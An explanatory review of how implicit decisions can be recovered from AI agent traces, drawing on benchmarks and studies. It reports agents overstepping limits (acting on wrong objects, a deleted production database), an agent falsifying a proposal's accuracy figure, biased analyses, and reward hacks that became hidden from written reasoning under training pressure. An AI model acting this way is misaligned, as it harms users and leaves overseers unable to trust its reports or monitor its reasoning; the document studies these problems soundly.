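# Recovering implicit decisions from the action traces of AI agents

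## What is an implicit decision, and what does a trace record of it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as looking up records, editing files, running commands or sending payments. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the finish. The record of a run is called a trace, or a "trajectory" in many papers. It contains the messages, the agent's tool calls and their results, and the reasoning the model wrote during the run, if that was saved.

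Instructions leave things out, and agents often fill the gaps with their own assumptions. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) observes that once a coding agent's code exists, it is difficult to tell the developer's assumptions from the agent's. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) also reports that agents in several industrial projects simplified, worked from outdated information or departed from the agreed architecture without review. Tests may not help much, because an agent that writes both the program and its tests can build the same assumption into both.

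Recovering implicit decisions means finding the places in the traces where the agent decided something that nobody had decided for it. There are four main methods. Process mining builds a flowchart from the logs of many runs and looks for the points where their paths split. Clustering groups similar runs or similar steps. A language model can read a trace and list the decisions in it. Counterfactual replay restores a run to an earlier state, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. All four are difficult because runs differ from one another at a great many steps, and most of those differences may not matter to anyone.

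### A run, line by line

In this constructed example, a shop uses an agent to handle complaints, and an employee tells it to "pay the compensation owed" on a late order of 120 euros. The agent's system prompt (standing instructions from the shop's developers) tells it to follow company policy. The agent has five tools, which let it look up an order, search the company's documents, open a document, issue a refund, and send a question to a supervisor.

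| Line | Kind of record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | Pay the compensation owed on order 4417 |
| 2 | Tool call | Look up order; number = 4417 |
| 3 | Result | Total 120 euros; nine days late; 5 euros already credited to the customer |
| 4 | Tool call | Search documents; query = "late delivery compensation" |
| 5 | Result | Two documents, "Delivery Terms" and "Customer Promise", both with the status "in force" |
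| 6 | Tool call | Open document; name = "Delivery Terms" |
| 7 | Result | Compensation for late delivery is 10% of the order value |
| 8 | Written reasoning | 10% of 120 is 12 |
| 9 | Tool call | Issue refund; order = 4417, amount = 12 |
| 10 | Result | Refund accepted |
| 11 | Final message | The customer now has the 12 euros of compensation |

Under the document that the agent left unopened, the refund is 15%, and the order record shows that the customer has already received 5 euros. Four refunds are possible, depending on which document the agent follows and how it treats the 5 euros, although none of these lines looks like a decision.

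| | Ignores the 5 euros | Deducts the 5 euros |
|---|---|---|
| "Delivery Terms" (10%) | 12 euros | 7 euros |
| "Customer Promise" (15%) | 18 euros | 13 euros |

An automatic check for "refund issued" passes all four.

The run contains one example of each of the three forms of implicit decision. Which document to open is an action choice, because the agent could have done something else at line 6. Whether to deduct the 5 euros is a value choice, because the agent issues a refund either way and only the amount changes. The agent also never asked the supervisor which policy applies, which is an omission.

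(The border between action and value is a bit soft. "Delivery Terms" is also a value inside a call, and a log that kept only the names of tools would show "open document" whichever document the agent opened. How finely someone names the actions decides which choices show up as actions at all.)

Value choices closely resemble the conventions that data analysis tasks often leave unstated. *Operon-S1* (2026), a decision controller for biomedical agents, keeps a registry of these conventions. Each entry holds a question, the possible answers with their meanings, patterns that detect whether the task already states the convention, and patterns that detect which value the agent used. For the refund, the question might be "are earlier credits deducted?", with yes and no as the answers. Such an entry defines a value choice well, but the registry can only find choices whose questions somebody thought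 of beforehand.

The most common omission is a question the agent did not ask. Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, gave a small IBM model requests for calendar events with up to four required fields missing or unusable ("Jack's usual slot"). With two fields missing, the first action was right in 10% of runs when a single call to the model both judged the request and acted on it. It was right in all runs when a separate step first estimated whether the information sufficed and a fixed rule then chose between asking and acting. With only ten runs per scenario and a small model, the results are weak evidence of how often today's best agents fail to ask, but they do show that the model chooses between asking and acting even when no step in the program corresponds to that choice.

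### Three tests

A decision point is a place in a run where the agent could have done something else. An implicit decision is a decision point that the specification left open and that the agent settled without presenting it as a choice. The specification means all the agent's instructions: the request, the system prompt, the tool definitions and any written rules. A choice is consequential when a different one would have changed the probability of an outcome that someone cares about.

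So a consequential implicit decision has to pass three tests, and they need different evidence: an alternative was open, the specification did not settle the matter, and the outcome depended on it. (The clause about presenting the choice is easier to check. Had the final message mentioned two policies in force and the use of the 10% one, the choice of document would have been explicit, however poor. Analysts of data-analysis code have a neighbouring term, "silent decision", for a choice that Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, find in the code and nowhere in the write-up.)

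Start with the alternative. In the notation of *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), a task $x$ and a history $\tau_t = ((a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_t, o_t))$ of actions and observations go into the agent, and the agent draws its next action from a probability distribution:

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, \tau_t)$$

*When to Intervene?* (2026) uses the same scheme but adds a third entry to each step for any recorded reasoning. Because the agent samples its action, a second run of the same task can go differently, which is the most direct evidence that an alternative was open. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on 500 software-repair tasks, repeating each task ten times under each of twelve configurations. Runs with identical set-ups often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, the word fragments that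 a model reads and writes. This happened even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always pick its most likely next token.

Comparing repeated runs can hide open alternatives or exaggerate small differences, though. An alternative counts as open if the agent's tools and permissions allowed it, however unlikely the model was to take it. Even if ten runs all open "Delivery Terms", "Customer Promise" was still an open alternative, because the tool would have opened either. Two runs may also differ by one word in a search query and converge a step later, and a token-level comparison would still count that as a divergence.

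We can check whether the specification settled the matter by reading the documents. *TestJack* (2026), which audits benchmarks for coding agents, has a usable rule: a requirement is explicit if an auditor can quote a clause that states it, and implicit otherwise. People leave out what they expect any reader to infer, which does no harm when writer and reader share the same background. If they don't, the prompt is underspecified, because it is unclear whether the agent had to meet the requirement at all. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes looking for underspecified requirements before deployment by constructing cases where plausible readings prescribe different behaviour.

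The 5 euros show how hard this test can be to apply. The instruction was to refund the compensation *owed*, which could mean the full amount minus the 5 euros already credited. But the earlier credit may have been a goodwill gesture for some other trouble, in which case the full amount is still due. Both readings are plausible and give different refunds, so the specification leaves the matter open. Someone who finds the second reading strained, however, might say that the agent simply made a mistake, and nothing in the trace settles that disagreement. The two policy documents are an easier case, since no clause ranks one above the other.

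*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents behave less consistently when the task is vague, as expected if gaps in the specification matter. On one of its two measures of agreement between repeated runs, ambiguous tasks scored 0.52 and structured tasks 0.72; on the other, they scored 0.79 and 0.89. The result is modest because each category had only three or four tasks. It also doesn't rule out that an agent could resolve an ambiguity the same way every time and so show no variation.

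The third test asks about the outcome. Write $s$ for the state of the run just before the choice, $a$ for what the agent did, $b$ for an alternative and $Y$ for the outcome. The choice is consequential for $Y$ if

$$P(Y \mid s, a) \neq P(Y \mid s, b)$$

where both probabilities cover everything the agent might go on to do afterwards. The definition makes consequence relative to an outcome. If $Y$ is "refund issued", none of the choices in the example has any effect. If $Y$ is "the customer gets the amount that the shop's lawyers would defend", at least one of them probably does. Consequence also depends on the other choices in the run. Suppose this customer complains about any payment below 10 euros. After "Delivery Terms", deducting the 5 euros brings the refund down from 12 to 7 and provokes a complaint; after "Customer Promise" it brings it from 18 to 13 and nothing happens.

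If runs that start identically end differently, that suggests some steps along the way affected the result. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a first attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times. These totals don't identify which steps made the difference.

People also have to choose which decisions to review before they know the outcome. Ullrich and colleagues list candidate criteria for this: a decision's potential impact on correctness, safety, security or compliance, how many components and people it affects, how weak the evidence behind it is, how hard it is to undo, and how much effort an independent check would take. The refund ranks low on these criteria, but the problem is larger if a shop pays ten thousand refunds by following the wrong document.

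### What a log can hold

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful answer to how much of this can be read from a trace. It surveys 71 works on evidence tracing, which means linking an agent's claims and actions to the evidence they are based on. The survey represents a run as a graph. Some nodes are things with content (a document, a tool's output, a final answer) and others are events (a tool call, a reasoning step). Nine kinds of link can connect them, and each link is labeled with how it came to be known. The agent's harness, the program that assembles the model's input and runs its tools, may have logged it, a person or a model may have inferred it afterwards, or the agent may have declared it.

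Of the nine links, "use" and "depend-on" matter most here. "Use" means that the harness supplied an item to a step, which a log can establish with certainty. "Depend-on" means that the step would have gone differently had the item been absent or different. A step may well depend on only one of the ten items it uses. No log records dependence, so someone has to infer it by removing or altering the item and rerunning the agent, or by tracking how information flows through the program.

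In the refund run, the order record was part of the input when the agent set the amount at line 9, so that step used the information about the 5 euros. However, the refund of exactly 12 suggests that this information did not influence the amount. It is more likely that the amount depended on "Delivery Terms", since 12 is 10% of 120, but this is also an inference. A model that has seen many shops pay 10% might have paid 10% without reading the document. Changing the figure in the document to 20% and running the step again would test this. Responsibility also has to be inferred. Wang and colleagues point out that a log can record that one agent in a team produced a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it. The order of the lines does not show this either, and they refuse to treat one line coming before another as a link.

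Their distinction between "trigger" and "depend-on" roughly matches the one between action choices and value choices. "Trigger" concerns whether a step happened, and "depend-on" concerns how it turned out, for instance which arguments it used. A log can record a trigger directly only when the harness itself launches a step in response to an event, such as a retry after an error. In that case, a programmer designed the branch and the agent made no decision. When the model itself chose to act on what it had read, the trigger has to be inferred, and these are the cases that could contain an implicit decision.

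Omissions are the decisions recorded least well. The agent never asked the supervisor, so the table has no line for that question and the graph has no node to link to. The survey defines a predicate for omitted sources, meaning those that were available to the run but support nothing in the answer. The predicate could identify a policy that the agent read and ignored, but it would miss an unasked question, which was never an available source. Noticing that a question is missing requires some expectation of what a run of this kind should contain. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* gives an example of such an expectation, also about refunds, in which an agent that has handled thousands of refunds below one hundred dollars should escalate its first four-figure one.

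Line 8, the written reasoning, belongs with the declared links because it is text that the model produced. Wang and colleagues rate such self-reports as the weakest kind of evidence, since a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on one it never mentions. Traces will often lack this line. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw reasoning of Claude models. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newer models they have to request it.

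Other lines may be missing as well. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for what software should log about agents, makes system instructions, input and output messages, and tool definitions opt-in. This is sensible, because messages contain personal data and tool definitions are long. But a log that follows the defaults can include the agent's name, the model and the number of tokens while omitting both what the agent had to do and what it wrote.

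### The part of the specification that users do not see

A missing system prompt is a serious problem for the second test, because nobody can judge that the specification left something open without having all of it, and the user's request is only a small part. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) measured how small that part is for five coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenCode). They installed each release in a fresh, empty environment, typed the same one-line prompt, and used a local server to intercept the agent's first request to its main model. This worked for 1,886 of 1,911 releases. They call the instruction text and tool definitions that the agent adds to the user's prompt the "instruction stack".

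In the latest releases, the full request ranged from 29,387 characters (OpenCode) to 124,873 (Qwen Code), and the user's prompt made up less than 0.1% of each. The test prompt was only 21 characters long, but a more realistic prompt of 500 characters would still make up less than 2% of even the smallest request. The interface generally does not show the full request. With effort, users can find parts of it in the source code of the four open-source agents, but Claude Code is closed-source. Reading the system prompt alone would not be enough, since it accounted for 13% of the characters in Claude Code's latest request, while tool definitions accounted for 77%.

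Some of this hidden text determines behavior that an outsider would attribute to the agent. In 186 of the 493 captured Claude Code releases, the instructions forbade the model to add comments to code unless asked. The instructions in later releases require it to match the density of existing comments. Someone who knows only the user's request and sees uncommented code in a trace from the earlier period would wrongly list "wrote no comments" as an implicit decision. The latest release also includes a tool for running several agents together. Its 19,290-character description restricts the tool to cases where the user explicitly asks for such a run, so an agent that works alone without that request is following its instructions rather than omitting a step.

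An analyst who is missing part of the specification will therefore mostly err by counting too many choices as unspecified. The analyst also needs the specification for the exact release, because 29% of the measurable updates from one release to the next changed an instruction or a tool. Claude Code once replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool and restored them a day later, so two runs a day apart started with quite different descriptions of the available actions.

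Even a captured stack may not settle the question, because it can be unclear whether a clause was meant for the case at hand. For the open-source agents, Paixão and colleagues traced the changes to 496 pull requests and single commits, 48% of which gave a reason for changing the instructions themselves. Their captures also stop at the first request, made in an empty folder. A real run then loads project rule files, packaged instructions for particular tasks and any documents the agent opens. Some of those documents, such as "Delivery Terms" and "Customer Promise", are rules the agent has to follow.

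## How often do agents make consequential choices that nobody specified?

Nobody seems to have measured how often agents do this in ordinary use. Researchers have instead removed information from instructions to see what agents do, or given many agents the same open-ended data analysis and compared their answers. In these experiments, agents usually decide the unspecified details without asking, and their decisions often change the outcome.

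### Instructions with a piece missing

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built UnderspecBench, a benchmark of 69 small jobs in DevOps (building, releasing and running software). Typical jobs are deleting stale branches, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. Each job comes in 32 wordings, which vary how clearly the instruction states the action (four levels), how precisely it identifies the object to act on (four levels), and whether the action affects a contained development system or a shared production one (two levels). The most precise instructions identify exactly one object, while the vaguest use a phrase like "the old one" that fits several. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, so any difference in behavior between wordings comes from the wording or from chance.

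A script compares the state of the system before and after each run. It records whether the agent carried out the intended action, whether it touched a wrong object, and whether it went further than necessary, such as by using too broad a command on the right object. An agent oversteps if it touches a wrong object or goes too far, even if it also does what the user wanted. When the target is vague, the task meets all three tests for a consequential implicit decision: the agent can act on other objects, the instruction doesn't specify which one is meant, and a wrong guess changes or deletes something that should have stayed as it was.

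Ji and colleagues ran five combinations of agent and model, all without asking a person to confirm any action.

| Agent and model | Did only the right thing | Overstepped | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
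| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

In every row, oversteps outnumber clean successes. Among the runs in which the agent acted at all, between 55.8% and 67.8% overstepped.

The vagueness of the target had the largest effect. From the most precise target to the vaguest, the share of runs in which agents acted fell only from 70.9% to 59.5%. Among those runs, clean successes fell from 67.9% to 8.6%, and actions on a wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. According to the logs, agents inferred a plausible object from what they found nearby and went ahead. Vagueness about the action itself did less harm, with clean successes falling from 50.9% to 29.4%. (Not all overstepping is gap-filling, though. Even with a precisely identified target, about a third of the runs that acted overstepped. Some of those had a vaguely worded action, but others may just have used a careless command.)

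Agents were hardly more careful when the possible damage was greater. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording pointed to a contained system and in 64.0% when it pointed to a shared or production one. Claude Code asked slightly more often in the second case, in 47.1% of runs compared with 42.0%. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent something specific to ask about, whereas danger does not. That seems plausible, but only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same files either way. The type of job made a much larger difference. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with at most 37.6% on any other type of job. Work in those two areas involves shared controls, where a change can affect far more than the object the user had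 in mind.

Whether an agent asks also depends on the program around the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often inside Codex as inside OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues conjecture that Codex makes asking easier by providing an explicit tool for it. If so, an agent's failure to ask is partly due to how its tools were designed.

### A filled gap and plain misconduct

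The choices in UnderspecBench are mostly about which object to act on. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of assumptions in agents that operate a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard. They call it "blind goal-directedness" when an agent pursues a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Two of their cases look similar at first, because in both the user gave a loose instruction and the agent filled in the missing details.

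In one case, a user asked an agent running GPT-4.1 to share notes with someone the user knew only slightly, and did not specify an access level. The agent shared them with the default setting, "Full Access". This is a filled gap, because the instruction allowed several access levels and the agent settled on one without mentioning it. The choice was poor given the hint about the recipient, but a user who wanted help with editing might have made the same one. It would be hard to spot in a trace, since accepting a default takes no separate action.

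In the other case, the user wanted to ensure a proposal was accepted. The agent, running GPT-5, deleted the section on weaknesses and changed a reported accuracy of 37% to 95%. Falsifying the figure is plain misconduct. The request left open how to improve the proposal, for instance by polishing the style, but no reasonable reader would think it left open whether to invent results. The quotable-clause rule from *TestJack* would wrongly classify the fabrication as a gap, because people rarely write "do not fabricate data" into a request. Deleting the weaknesses is less clearly misconduct, since some kinds of proposal don't need such a section.

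A clearer instruction would have fixed the first case. But if an agent is willing to falsify a result, the user can't be expected to rule out every way of doing so in advance.

Thirty of the 90 tasks that Shayegani and colleagues built were ambiguous or incomplete. Across nine models, agents showed blind goal-directedness in an average of 74.0% of these thirty tasks and completed the undesired action in 42.6%, as judged by a language model that mostly agreed with human annotators. Shayegani and colleagues tried out candidates on several agents and dropped the tasks that did not reliably produce the behavior, so these percentages don't show how often it occurs in general.

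The standing instructions also encouraged guessing. Most of the agents could return only code or a signal for "wait", "fail" or "done", and the prompt discouraged "fail". One model's prompt included the sentence "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." Because the instructions ruled out asking the user, not asking does not count as an implicit decision in these traces. The agents could still have chosen a narrower access level. When Shayegani and colleagues added an instruction to reflect on safety and context before each step, agents completed the undesired action in 29.2% of ambiguous tasks on average, down from 42.6%, although GPT-5's rate rose slightly.

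### Many analysts, one dataset

It is hard to say how much an access level matters. The effect of a choice is easier to judge in data analysis, because every run ends in a number and a verdict that can be compared with those of other runs.

Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices that a question and a dataset leave to the analyst, such as which observations to exclude, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. Analysts who let the results guide these choices, even unconsciously, will report false positives more often than their stated error rates imply.

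The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in 2013 that this can happen even if the analyst runs only one test. The analyst might have chosen another test if the data had looked different, and the usual calculation of statistical significance doesn't account for that. They called the branching set of possible analyses the "garden of forking paths".

Human analysts often get different results from the same data. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau et al., 2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. No two teams made the same major decisions or got the same set of results. The study tried to catalog every decision, but those it recorded explained less than 2.6% of the variance in the numerical results, which suggests that a list of recovered choices may explain little of an outcome. *Investigating the analytical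 robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) had at least five analysts reanalyze each of 100 claims, one per published study, and only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a set tolerance.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) replaced the human teams with agents. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and made all the other choices itself. The three hypotheses were that soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, that AI assistance makes programmers slower, and that people who watch more national TV news have policy views that match their ideology more closely. The study combined four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models) with five "personas", prompt framings that ranged from skepticism about the hypothesis to an order to find support for it. Of 4,946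 runs, 3,303 passed a language model's audit for invented results, wrong target quantities and invalid methods.

Even among the analyses that passed, estimated effects on the TV question ranged from negative to positive, and independent runs on all three datasets frequently reached opposite verdicts. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis depended heavily on the persona. It differed between the most skeptical and most confirmation-seeking personas by 34 percentage points on the TV question and by 66 on the programming question.

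However, much of that gap comes from agents following instructions. The strongest prompt told the agent to maximize the evidence for the hypothesis by any means and not to disclose this in the report. It specified the bias but left the choice of methods to the agent. Agents given this prompt more often removed outliers from the programming data, ignored survey weights in the TV data, and used less conservative standard errors in the soccer data.

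The choice of model also shifted the results, and it affected how many analyses were usable. The audit rejected 18% of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48% of those by Qwen3 Coder. (The auditor was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may have judged its own work kindly, although two of the authors checked a sample by hand and found no major disagreements.)

A smaller test by Bertran and colleagues comes closer to isolating the unspecified choices. They gave agents the method that one human team had documented in an earlier study of the soccer data, and let the agents deviate from it where they saw reason to. The estimates now clustered around the team's original result. Bertran and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to choices that the team's report left out. This is consistent with gaps in the specification causing much of the spread.

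The researchers compared runs by coding each one against a fixed list of analytic decisions. Balaji and colleagues report that about a third of the 1,120 items the researchers recovered were not on the list. When Balaji and colleagues analyzed the same runs themselves, they found that 60% of the most common decision points had no counterpart in the list. At least one unlisted decision changed a conclusion. A fixed list can therefore miss choices that are both common and consequential, even when experts write it for a single dataset.

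### How a belief steers the analysis

An agent may produce a biased result without being told to. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief, such as a view for or against immigration, and told it to analyze the data rigorously, without asking for a particular result. Each agent studied one of four questions: immigration and support for the welfare state, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, or gut bacteria and body mass index. The agents were Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. Each fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 to report. There were twenty agents for each of two opposing beliefs on each question, which produced 160 reports.

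On all four questions, the reports leaned towards the assigned belief. On immigration, the average estimates of the two camps of agents differed by 0.020. This gap was 72% as large as the 0.028 gap among 42 human teams with a stated view on immigration who had analyzed the same data. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any connection between immigration and attitudes to welfare, a gap of 0.008 remained. That gap must have come from how the agents analyzed the data, since there was no real effect to find.

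The logs show that the bias entered after the first round, in which the two camps got almost the same results. The results diverged as each agent used its earlier ones to decide what to try next, and the gap widened again when the agents picked a model to report. In one example, two agents saw nearly identical negative estimates and reacted in ways that would each look reasonable in isolation. The anti-immigration agent took the estimates as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and decided to adjust for those.

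Some individual choices were strongly associated with the conclusion. The odds of a positive conclusion were about a ninth as high when agents measured immigration by stocks (how many immigrants live in a country), and about five times as high when they measured it by flows (how many arrive). The odds of using flows were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. The instructions didn't specify which measure to use, so this is a value choice much like the one about the 5 euros in the refund example, but here its association with the outcome can be measured.

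Given only descriptions of the analytic choices in one analysis with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, a classifier ranked the two correctly 92% of the time. This does not necessarily contradict the 2.6% that Breznau and colleagues could explain, because predicting an estimate's sign is easier than predicting its size. The agents' analyses also come in batches of up to 100 from the same run, so they probably resemble one another more than separate teams' analyses do.

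Miao and colleagues use the logged analyses to measure how unusual a reported result is. Let $T$ be the result of an analysis drawn at random from those that passed review, and $t_0$ the reported result. Their "m-value" is

$$m(t_0) = 2\min\{P(T \le t_0),\; P(T \ge t_0)\}$$

The m-value is like an ordinary p-value, except that it compares a result with what other analyses of the same data might give, rather than with what the same analysis might give on new data. On the immigration question, the central 95% of estimates from different analyses covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the limited sample size did. Of the results reported by human teams, 13.5% fell among the most extreme 5% of the agents' distribution. Miao and colleagues read this as a sign of selective reporting,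 but it could partly reflect differences between human and machine analysts, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried.

Readers of the finished reports would have had trouble noticing any of this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and in 31 of 40 cases most of the human experts who read a summary of the method agreed. The experts agreed with one another only weakly, though, so "no major error" is a fairly imprecise standard.

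*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found less cause for concern. It examined twenty independent runs of Claude Code and Codex on the same immigration question. Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams and Claude Code varied them more, but the spread of estimates and the conclusions were broadly similar to those of the human teams. The agents also did not shift the particular choices through which anti-immigration researchers had moved their estimates. Both findings could hold if agents reach biased estimates in different ways than people do. In any case, widely varying choices do not necessarily lead to widely varying conclusions.

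### From experiments to ordinary use

All these rates depend on how often the instructions leave gaps, which the experimenters chose. UnderspecBench deliberately leaves the target less than fully specified in three quarters of its wordings. Oversteps of this kind would be far rarer if only one real instruction in fifty did so, but could be routine if most did. Users also know things that the test environments leave out, and an agent working in a familiar project may be able to tell which branch is "the old one".

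The analysis experiments probably exaggerate how much beliefs affect agents' everyday work. Miao and colleagues had each agent fit 100 models and choose one, and the two belief groups hardly differed after the first ten models. Someone who asks an agent for a quick regression gives it much less room to search. But a user who keeps asking for "another look" at a disappointing result may unintentionally recreate the experimental conditions.

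It is also unclear how much human supervision would help. The agents in UnderspecBench acted without approval, whereas many products ask before risky steps. But Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of such requests, and users can approve a command without noticing that it rests on a guess. They also describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, where an agent reportedly working on a staging (test) environment deleted the production database and its backups. The user had meant the work to stay within staging, but the instruction did not enforce that limit. This incident shows that such choices can do serious damage in real use, but not how often they do. Estimating their frequency would require a sample of ordinary runs with their full specifications and a reliable way to find the unspecified choices in them.

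## Does an agent's written reasoning record its decisions?

The easiest way to find choices that nobody specified is to read what the agent wrote about them. Most current models write out their reasoning (often called a "chain of thought") before they act, and occasionally a line of it starts with the word "decision". But a model can make a choice without writing about it, or give a reason that had little to do with what it did.

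### Reasoning, rationales and explanations

A trace can contain reasoning the model wrote before acting, a rationale the developers required it to give as it acted, and an explanation it gave afterwards.

In the refund example, the reasoning is line 8, "10% of 120 is 12", which covers the arithmetic but omits the second policy, the 5 euros and the supervisor. Writing helps a model with steps it might otherwise get wrong, and it doesn't need that help to open the first search result or accept a default. The model also does a lot of computation inside the network for every word it produces, and none of this appears as text. This hidden part may be growing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique for reasoning outside the usual written sequence.

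Developers can require the agent to give a reason, for example by adding a mandatory "reason" field to the refund tool. This makes the log much easier to search. But the field will usually hold a reason for the refund as a whole, such as "late delivery, 10% under Delivery Terms", which leaves out the 5 euros just as line 8 did. A narrower field ("earlier credits considered") would record them, but only if the developers had already thought to ask about earlier credits. If an agent never contacts the supervisor, there is no call and therefore no field to fill in.

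The order of the fields also matters. Language models write from left to right, so a reason written after the amount can only justify an amount the model has already fixed. Putting the reason first lets it influence the amount, which makes it a better record. But this order may also change the behavior that the log is supposed to record, because an agent that has to name its policy might look for a second policy.

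Explanations given after a run are the easiest to invent. If the shop asks the agent why it did not deduct the 5 euros, the agent might answer that the credit was a goodwill gesture. That answer is reasonable, but the model composes it from the text of the run and could write the same thing even if the 5 euros had played no part in its choice.

### How often reasoning omits a shortcut

To measure how often reasoning leaves out what influenced a model, researchers need some other way of knowing what influenced it. Write $h$ for a possible influence, such as a hint in the prompt. The quantity they want is

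$$P(\text{reasoning mentions } h \mid h \text{ changed what the model did})$$

To check the condition, researchers usually run the model with and without $h$. Shortcuts are easier to study because they often leave evidence in the finished work. Researchers can look for that evidence, then check whether the reasoning mentions the shortcut.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training accident at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features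 of the solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also describes a comparable run without visibility of the model's thoughts, in which mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This run works as a control and supports Google's view that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

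If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, then silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth, far less than the 61% figure might suggest. The remaining mentions were presumably shorter or used different words. Someone who read all the reasoning carefully would therefore have missed about one hack in nine at the start of training and more than one in three at the end. A keyword search would probably have missed more.

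It is unclear how well these rates carry over to ordinary implicit decisions. Reward hacks often take some planning, which gives the model something to write about, while sharing a file with the default access level takes none. This suggests that ordinary choices go unmentioned more often. But developers are less likely to penalize a model for discussing access levels than for discussing reward hacks. An outside analyst rarely knows what pressure training put on the reasoning. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, but the accident also shows that a developer can do so unintentionally.

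Models may also differ in how well they can control their reasoning when they have cause to. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its chain of thought better than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark created after the model's release.

### Decisions that show in later steps

If an agent's reasoning is missing, its later actions may still reveal what it decided. Some evidence comes from research on compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a long run's history with something shorter, often a summary, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a session that was compacted some time after the agent had made a decision.

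The agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, inside a harness called Pi. Its user complained that text copied from Pi's screen contained stray line breaks and spaces. After some investigation, the agent decided to intercept Pi's own copy function, but it stated this plan only in its reasoning. The first compaction came well after that, but before the agent had written any code for the plan. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that copying with the mouse could not be intercepted.

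Woolford and Suzuki repeatedly restored the session to the moment before compaction and let it continue, changing only the compaction method. They counted a run as keeping the decision if the code it delivered hooked into Pi's own mouse-selection copying.

| What the agent had to go on | Runs that kept the decision |
|---|---|
| Full history, no compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Its own messages word for word and a short form of each tool call; could look up its old reasoning | 24 of 35 |
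| The same record, but could not look up its old reasoning | 40 of 70 |
| A mechanical digest of the session | 12 of 35 |
| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |

The agent kept to its decision in 40 of 70 runs even though it could no longer reach the passage that stated it. In some of those runs it would have done so anyway, since an agent can work out the same plan again from Pi's code. The digest and summary runs give a rough estimate of how often this happens, because the agent kept to the decision in 25 of those 70 runs. The difference between the two rates is 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 36.

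Woolford and Suzuki suggest that the decision survived in what the agent went on to write and do. Right after forming the plan, the model had announced that it would check how extensions connect to the terminal interface, and had searched the code for that connection. Neither step makes much sense unless the agent already had something like the plan in mind. Runs that quoted or paraphrased this announcement after compaction kept the decision in 21 of 28 cases, compared with 19 of 42 for the others. (This was an exploratory comparison, and a more careful run might do both things without one causing the other.)

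This is encouraging for analysts who cannot see the reasoning, as with Claude models. But the study covers only one session, and the reader of the record was another run of the same model, which may recognize its own patterns better than a person would. A follow-up with GPT-6.1 Terra, which had not produced the original session, reduces the second concern. That model kept the decision in 14 of 20 runs with the word-for-word record and in none of 20 with its own summary.

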